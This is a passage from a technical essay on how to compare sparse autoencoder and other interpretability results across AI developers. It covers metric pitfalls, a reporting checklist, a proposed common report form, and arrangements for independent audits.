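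One extreme token can raise or lower a passage's FVU. In an invented example, a passage has 1,023 ordinary tokens, each with a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 25, and one extreme token with a squared distance of 100,000. Without the extreme token, FVU is 0.25. With it, FVU is 0.13 if the SAE reconstructs that token perfectly and 0.37 if the squared error on it is 50,000.

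Some of Google's and Qwen's SAEs are fairly well matched in sparsity and width. Google has SAEs with about 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 50, and Qwen has SAEs with about 82,000 latents and exactly 50 active per token. The evaluator would have to measure Google's L0 on the test text, because 50 is only a training target. But *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post accompanying the release, recommends the 262,000-latent SAEs to most users. Those are more than three times as wide as Qwen's, so comparing the SAEs people are likely to use would favour Google. Neither paper's section on training gives the number of training tokens, which also affects how well a wide SAE performs.

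Even choosing which layers to compare takes some care. Google numbers layers from 0, and Qwen's table numbers them from 1. Google's layer 31 is therefore the 32nd of 62. The layer at the same relative depth in Qwen's 64-layer model is number 33.

McDougall and colleagues made Google's SAEs for chat models by fine-tuning the base model's SAEs on conversations. The prompts came from public collections, and Gemma wrote the answers. The Qwen team trained its SAEs on private pretraining data, even for the instruction-tuned model. For this reason alone, a test on chats would favour Google's SAEs, and a test on web text might favour Qwen's.

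Google provides SAEs trained with extra seeds for only one combination of width and L0 at its selected layers. These could give a rough estimate of training noise for similar SAEs on the same model, but an evaluator would have to train more Qwen SAEs to estimate the noise in Qwen's.

**Understanding.** McDougall and colleagues report autointerp scores, while the Qwen team reports steering examples and classification results. The two teams' results measure different things. Karne tested Gemma 3's published labels in Serbian and found weaknesses that an average score can hide.

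The published numbers therefore can't support a ranking. An outsider with enough computing power could measure the same quantity against the same baseline, at the same sparsity and on the same data, and could estimate the noise by training more SAEs. They would still need other evidence to decide whether the resulting score measures understanding. The main advantage of open suites here is that outsiders can run tests that the developer didn't think of or preferred not to run. Karne's test, for example, didn't require Google's cooperation.

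### A checklist for autointerp scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist for autointerp scores, with one entry for each source of variation in their experiments:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent random draws, with a note of the limitation if there was only one
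- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for the last entry. A researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing one part of the procedure, and calculates the intraclass correlation (ICC) and the lift. The ICC should be at least 0.5. The lift measures how much the lists of best-scoring latents from two runs overlap. It is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, then divided by the value expected from random lists, and it should be at least 2. They recommend varying the random draw by default, since it takes the least work and is often the largest source of instability. They reject the even easier check of whether the descriptions stay similar, because descriptions can stay similar while their scores change a lot.

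The lift threshold is easy to pass by luck when the lists are short. If two top tens from 250 latents share just one latent, the lift is about 2.5. Two random lists share at least one latent about 34 per cent of the time, so a meaningless ranking would pass that often if a researcher made only two draws. Five draws give ten pairs of lists to average, which reduces the chance to a few per cent. The ICC threshold is harder to pass by luck, and a report should require both.

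The ICC threshold has a different weakness, because the developer can choose what to vary. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, all four scoring methods fell below the threshold when the random draw changed, but two passed easily when only the wording of the descriptions changed. A developer could therefore meet the checklist's request for at least one stability measure by reporting a passing ICC for reworded descriptions. A common form should require a test across random draws and allow other tests in addition.

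Failing the check doesn't rule out comparing averages, which can be steady even when the scores of individual latents aren't. Van der Ben and colleagues also say that passing is a minimum condition for a reliable comparison but doesn't show that a score is valid.

The checklist leaves out the model that scores the descriptions, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that a different scoring model could change the results. The form should list both that model and the languages of the test passages.

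### A protocol with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose a broader protocol that also covers circuits, steering and classifiers trained on activations. It evaluates an explanation on five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness** compares the importance a method assigns to a component with the measured effect of intervening on that component, for example by correlating the two over many inputs.
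- **Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Loss recovered and FVU are both measures of it.
- **Stability** is whether the findings survive changes to the seed, the settings or the wording of the input.
- **Causal validity** has three parts. Ablating the components should damage the behaviour, keeping only those components should preserve it, and other behaviours should be largely unaffected.
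- **Human interpretability** is whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

Researchers following the protocol first state the model, layers and behaviours they will study and what would count as success. They choose baselines such as random directions, principal components and single neurons, then apply their method with several seeds and settings. Finally, they score all five dimensions and report all the results, including failures. Scoring and reporting every dimension would improve published comparisons the most, because a developer with an excellent reconstruction score would also have to show how its latents perform in interventions.

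Two developers could follow the protocol and still publish incomparable numbers, because it was designed for evaluating methods. It allows zero ablation, mean ablation or random noise as the baseline for loss recovered. It measures specificity by dividing an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours, so a developer could double its score by testing fewer controls. If an intervention has an effect of 1 on the target and 0.1 on each control, its specificity is 0.34 with nineteen controls and 0.71 with four.

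The measure of sensitivity to settings also depends on whether a developer reports FVU or explained variance. It is the difference between the best and worst results divided by their average. If FVU ranges from 0.04 to 0.06, the sensitivity is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40. The same results reported as explained variance range from 0.94 to 0.96, and the sensitivity is 0.02/0.95, or about 0.02.

Scores on human tests also depend on the subject model. If people can predict developer A's model correctly 90 per cent of the time without an explanation, and developer B's 60 per cent of the time, a perfect explanation could add only 10 percentage points for A, while a mediocre one could add 20 for B. The form should therefore give accuracy with and without the explanation, not only the difference.

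Barez and colleagues list several limitations of their framework. Other metrics may suit some purposes better, and the thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis. Scoring all five dimensions takes a lot of computation, human studies are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on one task may do badly on another. They describe the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

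### A common report form

The form below combines these proposals with the requirements from earlier sections. The right-hand column shows which premise each entry helps a reader check.

| Entry | What the developer reports | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | Exact version, total layers, numbering convention, hook point | Same quantity |
| Calculation | Evaluation code and the order of averaging | Same quantity |
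| Raw losses | Normal loss, loss with the reconstruction, loss under zero and mean ablation, bytes per token | Baseline |
| Raw errors | Squared error, variance and mean activation for each domain | Baseline, data |
| Excluded tokens | The exact rule, separately for training and testing, and the share removed | Baseline, data |
| Frontier | Measured L0, width, training tokens and dead latents at each point | Sparsity and width |
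| Text | Corpus version, languages, chat template, passage length | Data |
| Repeats | Scores for each evaluation seed and each training seed | Noise |
| Descriptions | Describing and scoring models, examples, draws, ICC across draws | Noise, understanding |
| Controls | Scores for a random SAE, principal components and a simple classifier | Understanding |
| Predictions | Success on held-out interventions or human tests, with and without the explanation | Understanding |
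| Effort | Compute, number of configurations tried, rule for choosing the published one | Equal effort |

For circuits, the frontier entry would contain faithfulness at each circuit size, and the raw scores under each ablation method would replace the losses.

Most of these entries are raw values from which readers can calculate scores themselves. If a developer publishes the four losses, readers can calculate loss recovered using either mean ablation or zero ablation. With the raw errors, they can also choose their own domain weights for FVU. They can't make these choices if the developer publishes only a final score, such as "98 per cent".

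The entry on excluded tokens would have helped in the Qwen example, where the filter can't be reproduced exactly without the missing threshold. Numerical precision doesn't need its own entry unless a developer uses less than 16 bits, because Lieberum and colleagues found that reducing the precision of the model and the SAE from 32 to 16 bits had a negligible effect on delta loss.

The effort entry helps readers assess claims that one model is easier to interpret than another and judge whether a score is the best of many attempts.

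### Who could run the test

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to test its own model, because it already has the weights and doesn't have to expose them to anyone else. But the developer can then choose the layer, seed and configuration after seeing the results. Private code makes this hard to detect, and even complete code doesn't reveal the runs a developer left out.

Developers can also train directly on the metric, sometimes for good reasons. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. They minimise

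$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The factor $\alpha$ is recalculated as training proceeds but treated as a constant when computing gradients. With $\beta=1$, a 1 per cent reduction in KL counts as much as a 1 per cent reduction in MSE. This is a sensible way to find latents that matter to the model. But if A's developer fine-tunes this way and B's doesn't, a fidelity score based on KL will partly reflect the training objective.

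An outside auditor could choose the layers and keep the test passages secret until the developer had submitted its SAEs. With only a file of activations, the auditor could measure FVU, L0, concept detection and autointerp scores. The roughly 2 million activations in Lieberum and colleagues' evaluation set would take up only about 30 gigabytes, compared with the 100 or so tebibytes they needed to store 8 billion activations from one location in Gemma-2-9B. Delta loss and circuit tests require more access, because the auditor has to change activations while the model runs. Measuring training noise requires enough activations and compute to train several SAEs.

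An auditor who received only a file of activations would have to trust that they came from the model the developer sells. The developer could submit an earlier version, or one without the safety training that complicates its internals. The auditor could compare the tested model's predictions with the public product's on the same prompts, although the product's system prompts and filters might cause differences. If developers choose and pay their auditors, those with lenient rules may attract more business, which is a reason to publish the rules and the raw results.

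The third arrangement requires no access to closed models. Every developer applies its interpretability method to the same open model, such as Gemma 3 27B, and submits the result to a common test. The baseline, tokeniser and test data are then identical, and anyone can repeat the evaluation. SAEBench and *MIB* already compare methods this way, and this arrangement would use the same approach to compare companies.

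Comparing results on a shared reference model would rank the developers' methods but provide little information about their products. A company could assign its best researchers to the reference model and hardly study the one it sells. It could also tune its method to the reference model, and Google would have a head start if that model were Gemma. Even a fair result might not transfer to a much larger model, since SAEs on larger GPT-4-family models needed more latents to reach the same error.

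Combining the arrangements would make each form of gaming harder. A developer could enter its method in the open test, commit to using the same recipe and a stated compute budget on its own product, and let an auditor choose the layers and score the result. A much lower score on the product than on the reference model would show that the method's success had not carried over, though it wouldn't prove that the product is harder to interpret.

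### Fixing a form without fixing a score

There is a serious argument against standardising anything yet. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. McDougall and colleagues repeated this in 2025, adding that they had become less excited about fundamental research into new SAE designs and more interested in circuit analysis and practical uses. A 2024 rule based on reconstruction error would have tied developers to a measure that the researchers using it considered provisional.

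Chanin's audit of SAEBench supports this argument, since it recommended dropping two of the benchmark's metrics, SCR and TPP. If regulators had made those scores mandatory, developers would have had a reason to keep optimising them after researchers lost confidence in them.

Newer methods may not fit the metrics at all. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation will influence the words a model produces, and activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Neither rewrites an activation as a sum of latents, so neither has an L0. Verbalisers also need a control that SAEs don't, because they may infer the original text and answer from that, without reporting anything about how the model processed it. A form designed only for SAEs would omit this control, and a developer might keep using SAEs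 simply because they fit the form.

Disclosure can be standardised separately from scoring. Requiring a developer to state which tokens it excluded, how many seeds it ran and what the raw losses were doesn't commit anyone to a particular measure of interpretability. If researchers later abandon loss recovered, the raw losses will still be usable. Waiting would leave more results without these details, and such results often can't be repaired later, particularly if the developer has retired the model.

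Disclosure rules can still favour one method, so the form should let developers mark an entry as inapplicable and explain why. The entry on predictions should apply to every method, because a developer can use an explanation from an SAE, a circuit or a verbaliser to predict what the model will do on new inputs or after an intervention, and someone else can check the prediction. A regulator that wanted comparable evidence could therefore require the form and a set of tested predictions, set a date for revising both, and let developers choose which interpretability scores to report.
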